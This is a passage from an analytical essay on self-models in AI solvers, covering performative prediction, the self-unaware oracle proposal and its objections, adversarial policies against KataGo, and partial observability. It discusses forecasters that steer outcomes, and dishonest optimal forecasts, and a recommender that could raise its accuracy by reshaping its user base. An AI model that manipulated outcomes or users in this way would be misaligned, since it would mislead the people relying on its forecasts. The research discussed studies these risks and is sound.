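Retraining leads to a forecast of 75%, which is stable and exactly right. But the optimal forecast is 83.3%, even though it overstates the chance of heads, because the exaggeration pushes the coin further towards heads and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to *learning*, which means fitting the current data.

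The difference is tiny here, but it can be large. Suppose an event happens with probability 0.1 + 0.8p when the forecast is p. Starting from 90%, retraining gives 82%, then 75.6%, and eventually 50%. At 50% the forecast is accurate and the average squared error is 0.25. A forecast of 100% would make the event happen 90% of the time, for an error of only 0.10, and a forecast of 0% would do equally well. Retraining therefore leads to the forecast with the highest error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) identifies a range of sensitivities in which this can happen. It also mentions a self-fulfilling case in which predicting that a student will do badly in an exam may discourage them from studying.

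The forecaster's goal matters because a stable forecast can be useless and an optimal one can be dishonest. Using a *strictly proper scoring rule* does not eliminate the dishonesty. Under such a rule, for example squared error, a forecaster with no influence on the outcome scores best by reporting what it believes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that for every such rule, the outcome can depend on the forecast in a way that makes the best-scoring forecast differ from the one that would come true, even when exactly one would. For yes-or-no questions, the paper also develops rules that make the dishonesty as small as the designer likes.

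A program that only refits to past data doesn't search for ways to influence what it predicts, but it may start to if someone changes how it learns. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers a recommender system that could raise its accuracy either by predicting its users better or by changing the mix of users it has. A learner may not use the second option until a change in the learning algorithm or training regime reveals it.

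### When correction is not enough

A forecast of a single election can't be corrected over repeated rounds, so a forecaster that ignores its own effect will be wrong. Even where there are many rounds, they can be slow. Kehrenberg and colleagues expect traffic to settle within hours of new route advice, whereas loan applicants may take years to adapt to a bank's new model, and the bank may wait years more to see who defaults. If the bank can simulate the response, it can run the rounds of correction on a computer before it lends any money. If it can't, Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no way to avoid the delay.

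A forecaster may also have data on only some of the people it needs to make predictions about. An app, for example, learns from its existing users but may need to make predictions about everyone who might join. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when both groups react to the predictions. In the worst case, the existing users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so the forecasts look accurate in the data but fail for the population. The paper finds a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it, although retraining on the distorted data can sometimes strengthen the guarantees on the predictions.

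Sudden jumps in the outcome as the prediction changes are another obstacle. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. No single prediction comes true, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can still be right on average if it randomizes. For instance, it could predict 0.49 half of the time and 0.51 the other half. The outcome would then be 1 half of the time, so the average prediction and the average outcome would both be 0.5.

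In each round of his method, the program publishes a forecast, observes the outcome, and adjusts its forecasting rule so that its errors cancel out on a chosen list of tests, such as whether it is right on average for smokers. The finished forecaster picks one of the earlier rules at random for each forecast. After n rounds, the remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/√n, even if the response has jumps, and the method does not require knowing the response. The program's record of past errors is perhaps a thin self-model, but it contains nothing about how forecasts change outcomes.

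This answers Morgenstern more fully than the 1954 result did, but the guarantee is weak. In the randomized example, the outcome is always 1 after a forecast of 0.49, and only tests that treat 0.49 and 0.51 almost alike fail to detect this. Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can pass every test of this kind and still have the highest possible error, as the forecast of 50% did above. The stable forecasts his procedure finds are therefore not necessarily optimal.

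To find an optimal forecast, a program generally has to know how the world would respond to forecasts it is not currently making, so it needs either experiments or a model of that response. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that anyone can check whether a program is stable from the data it produces, but checking whether it is optimal requires comparing that data with the data every other program would produce.

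It is hard to say how often real cases satisfy the conditions for convergence. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has built a dataset by deploying a series of models and recording how people responded to each. Experiments instead use invented responses, either on their own or added to real data.

### A model of the response is not a self-model

A model of R represents how the world reacts to a published forecast, regardless of who publishes it. If a rival program published 20 in the first example, the outcome would still be 20. With the forecast counted as the output, two programs that give the same forecasts get the same outcomes, so the problem passes the formal test for leaving the solver out. Like a chess program that works out how a move will change the board, a forecaster that solves p = 10 + p/2 needs to represent its output, but not its own policy, computation, errors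 or hardware.

People may respond to the forecasting rule itself. Loan applicants who learn how a bank scores them may rearrange their finances to suit the rule, and the bank's data then depend on decisions it would have made about applicants it never sees. The original theory allows for this because the data distribution, D, depends on the program's parameters. Kehrenberg and colleagues think this is more than most situations require, since the public usually sees only the predictions. They describe a later version in which two programs that behave identically must produce the same response, and a narrower one in which each person's outcome depends only on the prediction about that person. Some American school districts, for example, give extra help to pupils with a low predicted chance of graduating. The help changes a pupil's prospects, but in the idealized case predictions about other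 people have no effect on that pupil.

### Feedback from one problem to the next

A solver can also affect its future problems without changing the answer to any of them. Suppose biologists train a new structure predictor partly on AlphaFold's predictions. The new program may repeat AlphaFold's mistakes, but every protein still folds the same way. If people study engine games and take up different openings, a program that learns from human games will be trained on different positions, but the minimax value of each position stays the same.

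Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this a *data feedback loop* and treat it as a variant of retraining. One worry about language models is *model collapse*, in which a model trained on the output of earlier models fails to capture important parts of the original data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a result that this kind of retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough. Solvers can also influence which problems they are given. In a *dynamic benchmark*, for example, the organizers add cases that current models get wrong.

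The danger of training a program on its own output depends largely on whether something independent checks that output. AlphaZero trained entirely on its own games, but the rules of chess determined who had won each one. When a program generates formal proofs for its own training, a proof assistant's kernel can check them first. A predicted protein structure has no comparable check short of an experiment, so an error could pass from one generation of programs to the next. People can label predicted structures to keep them separate from measured ones, so the predictor doesn't need to recognize its own work.

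The wording of a question can determine whether a solver can change its answer. A solver cannot change the answer to "Does this conjecture follow from the axioms?", but it can change the answer to "Will anyone prove this conjecture by December?" by finding a proof in November. The second question is a forecast about the world that contains the solver, although it looks like a question about mathematics.

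### An oracle with no concept of itself

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) proposes a way to keep a system from steering the world it forecasts, which is to prevent it from learning that it is part of that world. The system would learn a model of the world by predicting missing pieces of a huge body of data, such as the internet. To look for a cancer treatment, its operators would have a program search this model for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years. They would read the scenario and test the treatment themselves.

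If an oracle worked, news stories about it would enter its data. Byrnes expects the oracle to learn about "an oracle on a supercomputer in Mexico" as it learns about anything else, without concluding that the stories are about itself. To keep later answers from depending on such oracles, the operators could ask how a group without one would make a discovery.

One commenter under the post objected that a system often predicts the world better if it knows that it affects the world. In the example where the outcome is 10 plus half the prediction, a forecaster with this knowledge avoids an error of 5 in the first round, but refitting would gradually remove that error anyway. The knowledge therefore helps most when a forecast can't be repeated.

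A system might also get the benefit from a third-person description. If it had read that the outcome rises by half of what the Mexican oracle predicts, it could forecast 20, provided it could work out what that oracle would predict. Byrnes would still call the system self-unaware, but it would be using a representation of its own policy to choose its output. That representation is a self-model in the sense used here, even if the system does not label it "me". Byrnes accepts that the model could not be perfect, because an exact simulation of the system would have to contain another exact simulation, and so on without end.

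The same commenter's main objection was that nobody knows how to make a learning process produce a world model without a self-model, or how to tell in advance whether it has. Byrnes had offered three illustrations: a descendant of the language model GPT-2, an algorithm like the human neocortex, and *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized method that considers every computable way of predicting the data. The commenter thought the first two could well become self-aware. Byrnes defended the general idea but conceded that Solomonoff induction was not an obvious example either, and he corrected the post.

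Rubi and Johannes share Byrnes's aim and the commenter's doubt in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a later post that cites him. Historical training data contain no cases in which the oracle's own prediction affected the outcome, so they do not determine what the oracle will do once its predictions start to affect outcomes. Removing its concept of itself would require either tools that could find that concept inside the system or data censored so thoroughly that the system could not infer its own existence. It might be able to infer this just from the fact that machines can make predictions.

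They consider a different method easier to implement. The operators occasionally hide a prediction until the outcome is known, and train the system only on those occasions. If the outcome without a published forecast is 10, the system learns to predict 10, which correctly describes a world where nobody sees its answer. But the method can fail when there are two such oracles, because each assumes that people will not see its own prediction but will see the other's. If people respond to whichever forecast they see, then

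a = 10 + b/2 and b = 10 + a/2

The only solution is a = b = 20, so the two oracles together produce the self-fulfilling forecast that hiding was supposed to prevent.

Byrnes thought that manipulation was impossible for a system with no knowledge of its own existence. That seems right for planned manipulation, but a system can influence an outcome without a plan. The refitting forecaster raised the outcome from 10 to almost 20 without any knowledge that it was doing so. In the same discussion, another commenter gave evolution as an example of a process that appears to preserve and improve itself with no concept of itself.

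A commenter also suggested that a system is self-unaware if no feedback loop gives it information about itself. They were unsure whether this condition was necessary, and doubted that a system that learns about the real world could meet it, since the system's own effects would be somewhere in the data. They had once worked for a company that removed personal details from customer records. The resulting records met the legal standard, but the company could still narrow any of them down to about three people.

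Byrnes replied that before a system can learn to influence the world, it needs both knowledge of itself, such as "I wrote 0 into this register", and knowledge of the consequences of what it does, such as that programmers act differently after reading the register. The commenter's condition removes the second kind of knowledge. Byrnes would rather remove the first by keeping the system's records of its own operation out of its world model. He saw this as a problem of hardware and software security, not data cleaning.

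SAT, chess and formal proof automatically meet the commenter's condition because their problem states leave out the solver. They do not automatically meet Byrnes's condition, since SAT solvers and AlphaZero both use records of their own searches to choose their next steps. These records are harmless because nothing in the formula or on the board connects them to people or machines outside. This protection comes from the task, so it disappears if someone gives the same program tools or hardware access that supply the connection. Byrnes's protection would be part of the system and could remain when the system is used in an open domain, but only if someone found a way to build it.

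## When other agents react to the solver

Drivers who follow a navigation app can unintentionally make its forecast wrong, while a chess opponent looks for a way to defeat every move the program makes. Yet a program could play chess and Go perfectly with no self-model, so both games look like counterexamples to the idea that a solver can leave itself out only if no other agent reacts to it.

### A guarantee against every opponent

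Suppose a program chooses between two moves, and the opponent's reply then ends the game. The table gives the program's final score, which the opponent wants to keep low.

| Program's move | Possible scores after the reply | Worst case | Average if the reply is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 or 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 or 9 | 2 | 5.5 |

Minimax compares the worst cases and chooses A, which guarantees a score of at least 3. The guarantee holds against a beginner, a world champion, or someone who has read the program's code. Someone who has read the code can predict this move, but every opponent sees it on the board before replying.

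In a longer game, a perfect program always plays a move that preserves the minimax value of the position. An opponent with the code can foresee the program's later moves, but this doesn't help, because the minimax value is already the program's result against the best reply at every turn.

An opponent who has read the solver's code makes the game policy-dependent, so two programs might get different results because of moves that neither will ever play. But if both programs play perfectly, neither gets less than the minimax value. A solver can therefore get a good result in a policy-dependent environment without modelling its own policy, though it might miss a chance to do better.

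The guarantee is a minimum, and a program that knows its opponent can often expect more. Let q be the probability that the opponent finds the reply that is worse for the program. The average scores are:

A: 3q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 2q

B: 2q + 9(1 − q) = 9 − 7q

B is better whenever q is below 0.8. The program needs to know something about the opponent to use this, but nothing about itself.

### Contempt

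Some chess engines have a setting called *contempt*, which represents an assumed difference in strength between the two players. In *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, Matthew Sadler explains how it works in Leela Chess Zero. For example, the user tells the engine that the opponent is rated 400 Elo points lower and asks for openings that give the best winning chances. (A 400-point Elo advantage corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.) The engine then looks for sharper play, and how much sharper depends on the rating gap.

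Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) defines the setting as the player's own rating minus the opponent's. The player's own rating matters because complicated positions favour whoever makes fewer mistakes. A person enters this rating, which is a very simple model of the player's errors. It need not describe the engine, since a human preparing for a tournament enters their own rating. According to Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024), a lower rating changes only the estimated chances of a win, draw or loss and doesn't weaken the engine's play to that level.

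A program's assumptions about its opponent matter most when it is losing. If only the result counts, every move in a lost position has the same minimax value, so minimax cannot rank them. The program has to guess which move the opponent is most likely to answer badly.

KataGo was in roughly this situation in July 2026, when it played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human Go player, who had a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points in each game. Shin lost the first game and won the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. In the second game, KataGo opened with a long standard sequence in which a single mistake can be very damaging. Shin followed it without error for more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* observes that KataGo had not accounted for who its opponent was.

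Shin, by contrast, had spent months studying KataGo. In The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he says the program takes no desperate risks even when it is behind. He also says he can't be confident of beating it consistently with two stones, and three games are too few to settle the matter. But the gap he describes is in KataGo's model of its opponent, not in any model of itself.

### Rock-paper-scissors

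A chess program can show its move before the opponent replies because both players can see the whole position. Minimax on a tree of moves no longer works as simply when players choose at the same time or hide information from each other.

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win count as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. A program that always plays rock loses every round to an opponent who knows its policy, and always playing paper or scissors is no better. Now suppose the program plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Its average score depends on the opponent's choice:

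- against rock: p − s
- against paper: s − r
- against scissors: r − p

These three numbers add up to zero. Unless all of them are zero, at least one is negative, and an opponent who knows the policy will pick it. For example, a program that plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly loses an average of 0.25 per round to paper. The only way to avoid a loss is to play each option a third of the time, which breaks even against anyone. The opponent must also be unable to predict the program's random numbers, or the mixture is no better than a fixed choice.

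A winning chess move wins regardless of how the program chose it. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that reacts to the program's policy, the value of a move depends on that policy, as in Newcomb's problem. Playing rock is safe if the program picks each of the three moves at random a third of the time, but it is a mistake if the program always plays rock.

Learners that rate single actions can do better here than in Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues report that some of them learn the even mixture against an opponent who knows their policy. More generally, suppose one side's gain is the other's loss, and the opponent knows the learner's policy and always chooses a best reply to it. A policy is ratifiable only if it guarantees the highest payoff that any policy can guarantee, so if such a learner settles on a policy, that policy has this guarantee.

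A program with a built-in three-sided die plays perfectly without a self-model. But to work out that the die should be fair, a program has to compare whole mixtures of moves, so it needs the same thin model of its own policy as a program that works out the answer to Newcomb's problem.

### Chess in the fog

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. If something blocks a pawn, the player learns that the pawn can't advance but usually not what is in the way. There is no check, and a player wins by capturing the enemy king, possibly with a piece the opponent never saw.

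*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, the first program to play Fog of War chess at a superhuman level. A player often has a million possible positions to consider, and sometimes a billion, given what they have seen. The player also has to think about what the opponent knows.

Suppose Obscuro has spotted the enemy queen, but the opponent doesn't realize it. The opponent's next move may depend on how they expect Obscuro to play without having seen the queen. To predict that move, Obscuro has to work out how it would play if it had not seen her. In ordinary chess, the best move never depends on what the player would do in some other position.

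This reasoning can continue for many steps. Zhang and Sandholm show two positions with little in common that are connected by nine steps of "I think that you think". Following every such chain could require considering 10^18 positions. In two-player Texas hold'em poker, it requires at most about 1.6 million, which fit easily in a computer's memory.

Obscuro cuts the chains short. It ignores a position if it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro knows the position isn't real. On each turn, it then goes through these steps:

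1. It lists every position consistent with what it has seen, usually no more than a million, and picks a few hundred at random.
2. It builds a small game from these positions and its analysis from the previous turn.
3. It computes an approximate *Nash equilibrium* of this game, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own.
4. It looks further ahead along promising lines, uses Stockfish to evaluate the new positions, and updates the equilibrium. It repeats this until its time for the move is up.
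5. It chooses at random from at most three of the most probable moves, and only if it judges the strategy safe enough for randomizing.

In a game like this, an exact equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the minimax value on average, even against an opponent who knows the strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to play each move with equal probability. Obscuro only approximates an equilibrium, and Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that the positions it ignores could sometimes matter.

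One test measures how much Obscuro gains by reasoning about its own play in imaginary situations. An earlier method kept that part of its strategy fixed from the previous turn, whereas Obscuro recalculates it along with everything else. Over 1,000 games, Obscuro scored 58.0% against a version of itself that used the earlier method.

Obscuro therefore uses a model of its own policy, including what it would do in situations that haven't arisen. The model is slightly inaccurate because it gives some probability to moves that the last step rules out. That inaccuracy seems worth accepting, since the program scored 70.2% against a version without the restriction. The restriction may help because many of the unlikely moves are errors in an approximate calculation, not useful bluffs.

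Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program. It won 97 of 100 completed games against people of varying strength, and it beat the top-ranked player 16–4. The match lasted two days, so the player had only one night to study the first ten games for weaknesses. Twenty games are not enough to show that Obscuro has none.

### Attacks on KataGo

The minimax guarantee applies only to perfect play, and no program plays full-size Go perfectly. A program's *exploitability* is how much the best possible opponent can gain against it beyond the minimax value. Researchers can't calculate this number for Go, but they can show that it is large by finding an opponent that beats the program.

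In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an opponent, which they call an adversary, against KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.

Programs like AlphaZero normally use their own network to predict the opponent's replies during a search. The adversary instead used KataGo's network, though it could not inspect the network's parameters. KataGo's opponent therefore received part of KataGo's policy as an input, like the extended environments in the formal test.

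The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that it would pass only when passing could not affect the result, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

Researchers trained a second adversary against the modified KataGo. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The adversary searched only 600 positions per move, but it won most games even when KataGo searched far more.

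| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows are for KataGo without the passing rule. At 4,096 positions, it is already much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million, each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary loses to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and that estimate often fell only a move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from its games. Without computer help, the expert won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap.

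KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where such an attack was under way. A version from May 2023 won all 50 test games against the original adversary while searching only 32 positions per move. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version, even though KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was the developers' training on ring positions, which by then had gone on for longer. Another alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced the convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. New adversaries beat all three:

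| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
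| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could recapture one, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The defences did make some attacks harder. The adversary with the elongated ring won only 4% of games when the defended program searched 4,096 positions.

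### Better play or self-knowledge

A solver that never makes a losing mistake doesn't need a self-model to withstand opponents that adapt to it, but playing better on average is not enough. KataGo's average play was already far above human level when it lost to a program that amateurs can beat.

A program that does make mistakes might benefit from a model of its errors. If KataGo had information that it misjudges rings, it could avoid them without learning to judge them correctly. Its own estimates did not reveal this weakness, and a warning about one kind of ring might not cover the next. Tseng and colleagues found that what the defended programs had learned about earlier rings did not seem to carry over to new ones, even though people see little difference between them.

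A model of its own policy could help a program by letting it search for ways to beat itself. The nine-round defence did something similar during training, using a separate adversary to find attacks. Finding them took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them, so a program could hardly repeat the process before every move.

KataGo's training may also have relied too much on one model of its opponent. In self-play, the opponent chooses moves exactly as KataGo does, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this narrow experience leaves it open to the ring attack. They suggest training against more varied opponents, or updating the program while attackers are still looking for weaknesses. Only the second method would require information about the program's own losses.

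### Drivers who know the car

Outside games like chess, other agents may respond to a known policy without trying to win. Bell and colleagues imagine testing a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way. Careful driving would probably do better in this test, with far fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys.

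If a company then sells thousands of careful cars, people learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting in front of them. Journeys take longer than in the test, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Bell and colleagues cite reports of drivers bullying timid self-driving cars this way. They also mention people who avoid clicking a cat video because they expect the recommendation system to show them many more.

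The test correctly measured the effect of a single day's driving, but it kept other drivers' expectations constant. To measure the effect of the policy, the company would have to let people learn how the cars behave, perhaps by using different driving styles in different cities.

A minimax guarantee is of little use to a self-driving car. The worst thing other drivers could do is crash into it on purpose, and a car that planned for this would never drive. It needs to predict realistically how people will respond to its policy. Engineers can make that prediction and build in a suitable driving style, and then the car needs no self-model. But a car that has to adapt to local drivers by itself probably needs to represent its usual behaviour as one of the causes of theirs.

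### Agents that predict themselves

The other drivers had formed beliefs about the car's policy. Because of beliefs like these, Meulemans and colleagues think agents that model one another should also predict themselves. The researchers focus mainly on situations where interests partly conflict and partly agree, such as climate negotiations and the board game Diplomacy, in which players bargain and make alliances.

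The most impressive results of reinforcement learning with several agents come from purely competitive games or purely cooperative tasks. Some newer methods let an agent predict how its actions will affect the way other agents learn, but they often assume that the others are not making similar predictions about it.

An agent's ability to predict itself can also help it predict others like it. Two AI systems may be alike because they come from the same base model or because they developed similar solutions to similar tasks. In a small example from Go, the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained only against KataGo also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, a separate program.

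A coordination game from Bell and colleagues shows how such a similarity can matter. Two players each choose a or b. They get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Suppose a learner plays against an opponent that always follows the same policy as the learner. If the learner has settled on b, it estimates that a would get it nothing, because the opponent is playing b. So it may stay with b and keep getting 1, although both would get 2 if it switched to a, because the opponent would switch too.

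Meulemans and colleagues apply the same idea to the *prisoner's dilemma*, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player always gets 1 more point by defecting, whatever the other does, so a rational player defects under classical game theory. But if the other player is an exact copy, the two will make the same choice, and an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's will cooperate.

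The copy doesn't have to be exact. If m is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, the expected payoffs on this reasoning are:

cooperate: 3m

defect: m + 4(1 − m) = 4 − 3m

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if m is above two-thirds. A program hard-wired to cooperate does well against its copy but gets 0 against a partner that always defects. To judge how far to trust an unfamiliar partner, an agent of this kind must estimate m by comparing the partner's likely behaviour with its own. A self-model is useful here because one fixed choice doesn't suit every partner.

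In the formal theory, an agent assigns probabilities to many possible *universes*, each of which describes the agent's environment and behaviour together. It updates these probabilities as it observes events and its own actions. The main results depend on a *grain of truth*, the condition that the true universe is among those the agent considers.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that, if this condition holds, the agents' predictions converge to the true probabilities of what will happen, and the agents come close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. The agents may still not cooperate, and their beliefs about choices they never make may be wrong.

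The grain of truth condition is hard to meet because an agent's list of universes must include some that contain other agents with equally long lists. Meulemans and colleagues construct idealized agents that meet the condition while considering every computable universe. They use a *reflective oracle*, a mathematical device that can answer questions about programs that consult the oracle. No real computer could run these agents exactly. A practical system would have to approximate them, and we would then have to assume that it meets the condition.

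The theory also relies on evidential decision theory, which Meulemans and colleagues consider rational for agents that are part of the world they predict. Causal decision theorists would disagree, as they do about Newcomb's problem, and the convergence theorem doesn't settle that dispute.

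## Hidden facts and the solver's own errors

A solver can have a reason to represent itself if a clock is running, its answers are published or a rival is observing it. Even when none of these applies, it may not know which state it is in. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot moving through an office building. The robot's wheels sometimes slip, and its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. The building doesn't react to the robot, but the robot has to work out where it is from a record of unreliable moves and readings.

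### The tiger behind the door

A *partially observable Markov decision process* extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a set of possible observations and a rule O(o | s′, a) that gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The solver receives o but not s′.

Kaelbling and colleagues have the solver keep a *belief state* b, which gives each possible state s a probability b(s) based on everything the solver has done and observed. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

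new b(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o)

The sum runs over the states the solver might have been in before. Dividing by P(o), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A correctly computed belief state keeps everything in the history that is relevant to the present state, so the solver can forget the rest.

A well-known example has two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The solver gains 10 points for opening the reward door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. After the solver opens a door, the problem starts again with the tiger placed at random.

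At first, each door has probability 0.5. If the solver hears the tiger on the left, the probability that it is there becomes:

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

If it hears the tiger on the left again, the probability rises to:

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

A sound from the right would instead have cancelled the first one and returned the belief to 0.5. If b is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door earns 10b − 100(1 − b) on average. On the last turn, the choices compare as follows:

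| Probability that the tiger is on the left | Open the right-hand door | Listen | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −45 | −1 | Listen |
| 0.85 | −6.5 | −1 | Listen |
| 0.97 | +6.7 | −1 | Open |

The best action differs across the three rows, even though the tiger may be behind the left-hand door in all of them. A solver that assumed the most likely state was the true one would open the right-hand door after a single sound from the left, and would lose 6.5 on average.

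Listening is worthwhile because of what the solver can do afterwards. Suppose it has three turns and starts with no information. It listens twice, and the two sounds agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. If they agree, it opens the other door. If they disagree, it listens again, since that is the least costly action left. The plan earns about 2.7 on average:

−2 + 0.745 × 6.7 + 0.255 × (−1) ≈ 2.7

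### Is a belief state a self-model?

Kaelbling and colleagues write that an agent has to take into account "its own degree of uncertainty". This makes a belief state sound like a model of the solver's knowledge. The tiger is certainly behind one of the doors, and the solver assigns a probability of 0.97 only because it has heard two sounds and not looked.

But the figure depends on the evidence, not on which solver has it. If another program took over after the second sound, it could use the same 0.97, and its best action would be the same. The belief state is therefore a model of the world under uncertainty. The task also passes the formal test for leaving the solver out, because any two solvers that take the same actions face the same probabilities of sounds and rewards.

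Planning to listen comes closer to self-knowledge, because the solver has to predict how a sound will change its beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues treat the belief state as the state of a larger, fully observable decision process, in which listening moves the solver from one belief to another much as a chess move changes the position. Under the definition used here, this is perhaps a thin model of the solver's own knowledge.

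A solver can act correctly without tracking probabilities. When the task continues indefinitely and later rewards count for less, the best policy from a 50–50 start is to listen until two more sounds have come from one side than the other, then open the door on the opposite side. A small counter can carry out this policy. Someone still has to work out the required lead, which depends on how accurate the listening is. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the lead has to be five sounds.

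Mistakes about this reliability are costly. Suppose a solver believes that its hearing is 85% accurate when the true figure is 65%. After two sounds from the left, it calculates a probability of 0.97, but the correct figure is:

0.65² / (0.65² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.78

The solver opens the right-hand door expecting to gain 6.7, but loses about 15 on average. Whether the missing fact concerns the solver depends on where we draw the solver's boundary, though the arithmetic is the same either way. Sutton and Barto usually count sensors as part of the environment, and on that view the solver has misjudged its surroundings. If the ears are part of the solver, it has a bad model of its own errors.

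### What full visibility adds

The tiger problem has all three features meant to explain chess: its rules are fixed, the solver affects the outcome only through its actions, and the tiger doesn't respond to the solver's habits. Yet a solver that remembers only the latest sound will do badly. A chess program needs no belief state because it also has *full visibility*. Its input contains the complete problem state, so one position has probability 1 and all others have probability 0.

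The problems on the usual list differ in how much of the relevant information the solver can see, though the list doesn't mention this. In SAT and formal proof, the solver can see all of it. In protein structure prediction, this is true only if the input includes everything that affects the shape. When CASP's organizers withheld the number of copies of each chain, that number was a hidden fact, and a predictor could reasonably have considered several possibilities.

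Whether a formula is satisfiable is also uncertain when a SAT solver starts, but the answer follows from the formula. The solver can find it by computing, whereas no amount of thought would reveal which door the tiger is behind. When the full state is visible, a solver doesn't need a belief about what that state is, but it can still make errors in reasoning about it.

### Walking beside a cliff

A solver's own errors can change the best move even when everything is visible, as an example in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), shows. A learner has to cross a grid four squares high and twelve wide, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. The learner loses 1 point for each move and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also returns it to the start.

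The shortest route goes up one square, along the edge and down to the goal. It takes 13 moves, for the best possible return of −13. But the learner is still exploring, so on 10% of its moves it picks one of the four directions at random. On any square beside the cliff, it therefore has a 2.5% chance of stepping off.

The textbook section *Q-learning* compares two learners that both explore in this way. Each keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward for taking action a in state s. After each move, it adjusts the estimate towards a target made up of the reward r it has just received and the value of what comes next:

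Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q for any action in the next state)

SARSA: r + γ × (the Q of the action the learner takes next)

In this task the discount factor γ is 1. Q-learning values the next state as if every later move will be the best one. SARSA sometimes takes a random next action and includes that action's poor value in its estimate.

Take the edge square that is six moves from the goal. With perfect play afterwards, continuing to the right is worth −6, going up or left is worth −8, and stepping off the cliff is worth −113, since the learner loses 100 and then needs 13 more moves. For a move into this square, Q-learning's target is −1 − 6 = −7. With the same values, SARSA's average target is:

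−1 + 0.925 × (−6) + 0.05 × (−8) + 0.025 × (−113) ≈ −9.8

The difference of 2.8 comes from one possible slip. As SARSA keeps learning, it also lowers the values of later squares, and the differences accumulate along the edge. It eventually takes a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning learns the correct values for perfect play, follows the edge and sometimes falls. Sutton and Barto report that Q-learning earns less reward than SARSA during learning.

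We can estimate when the detour pays. If ε is the proportion of random moves, a learner on the edge has a chance of ε/4 of falling from each of ten squares. Ignoring the extra moves after a fall, its expected loss is:

10 × ε/4 × 100 = 250ε

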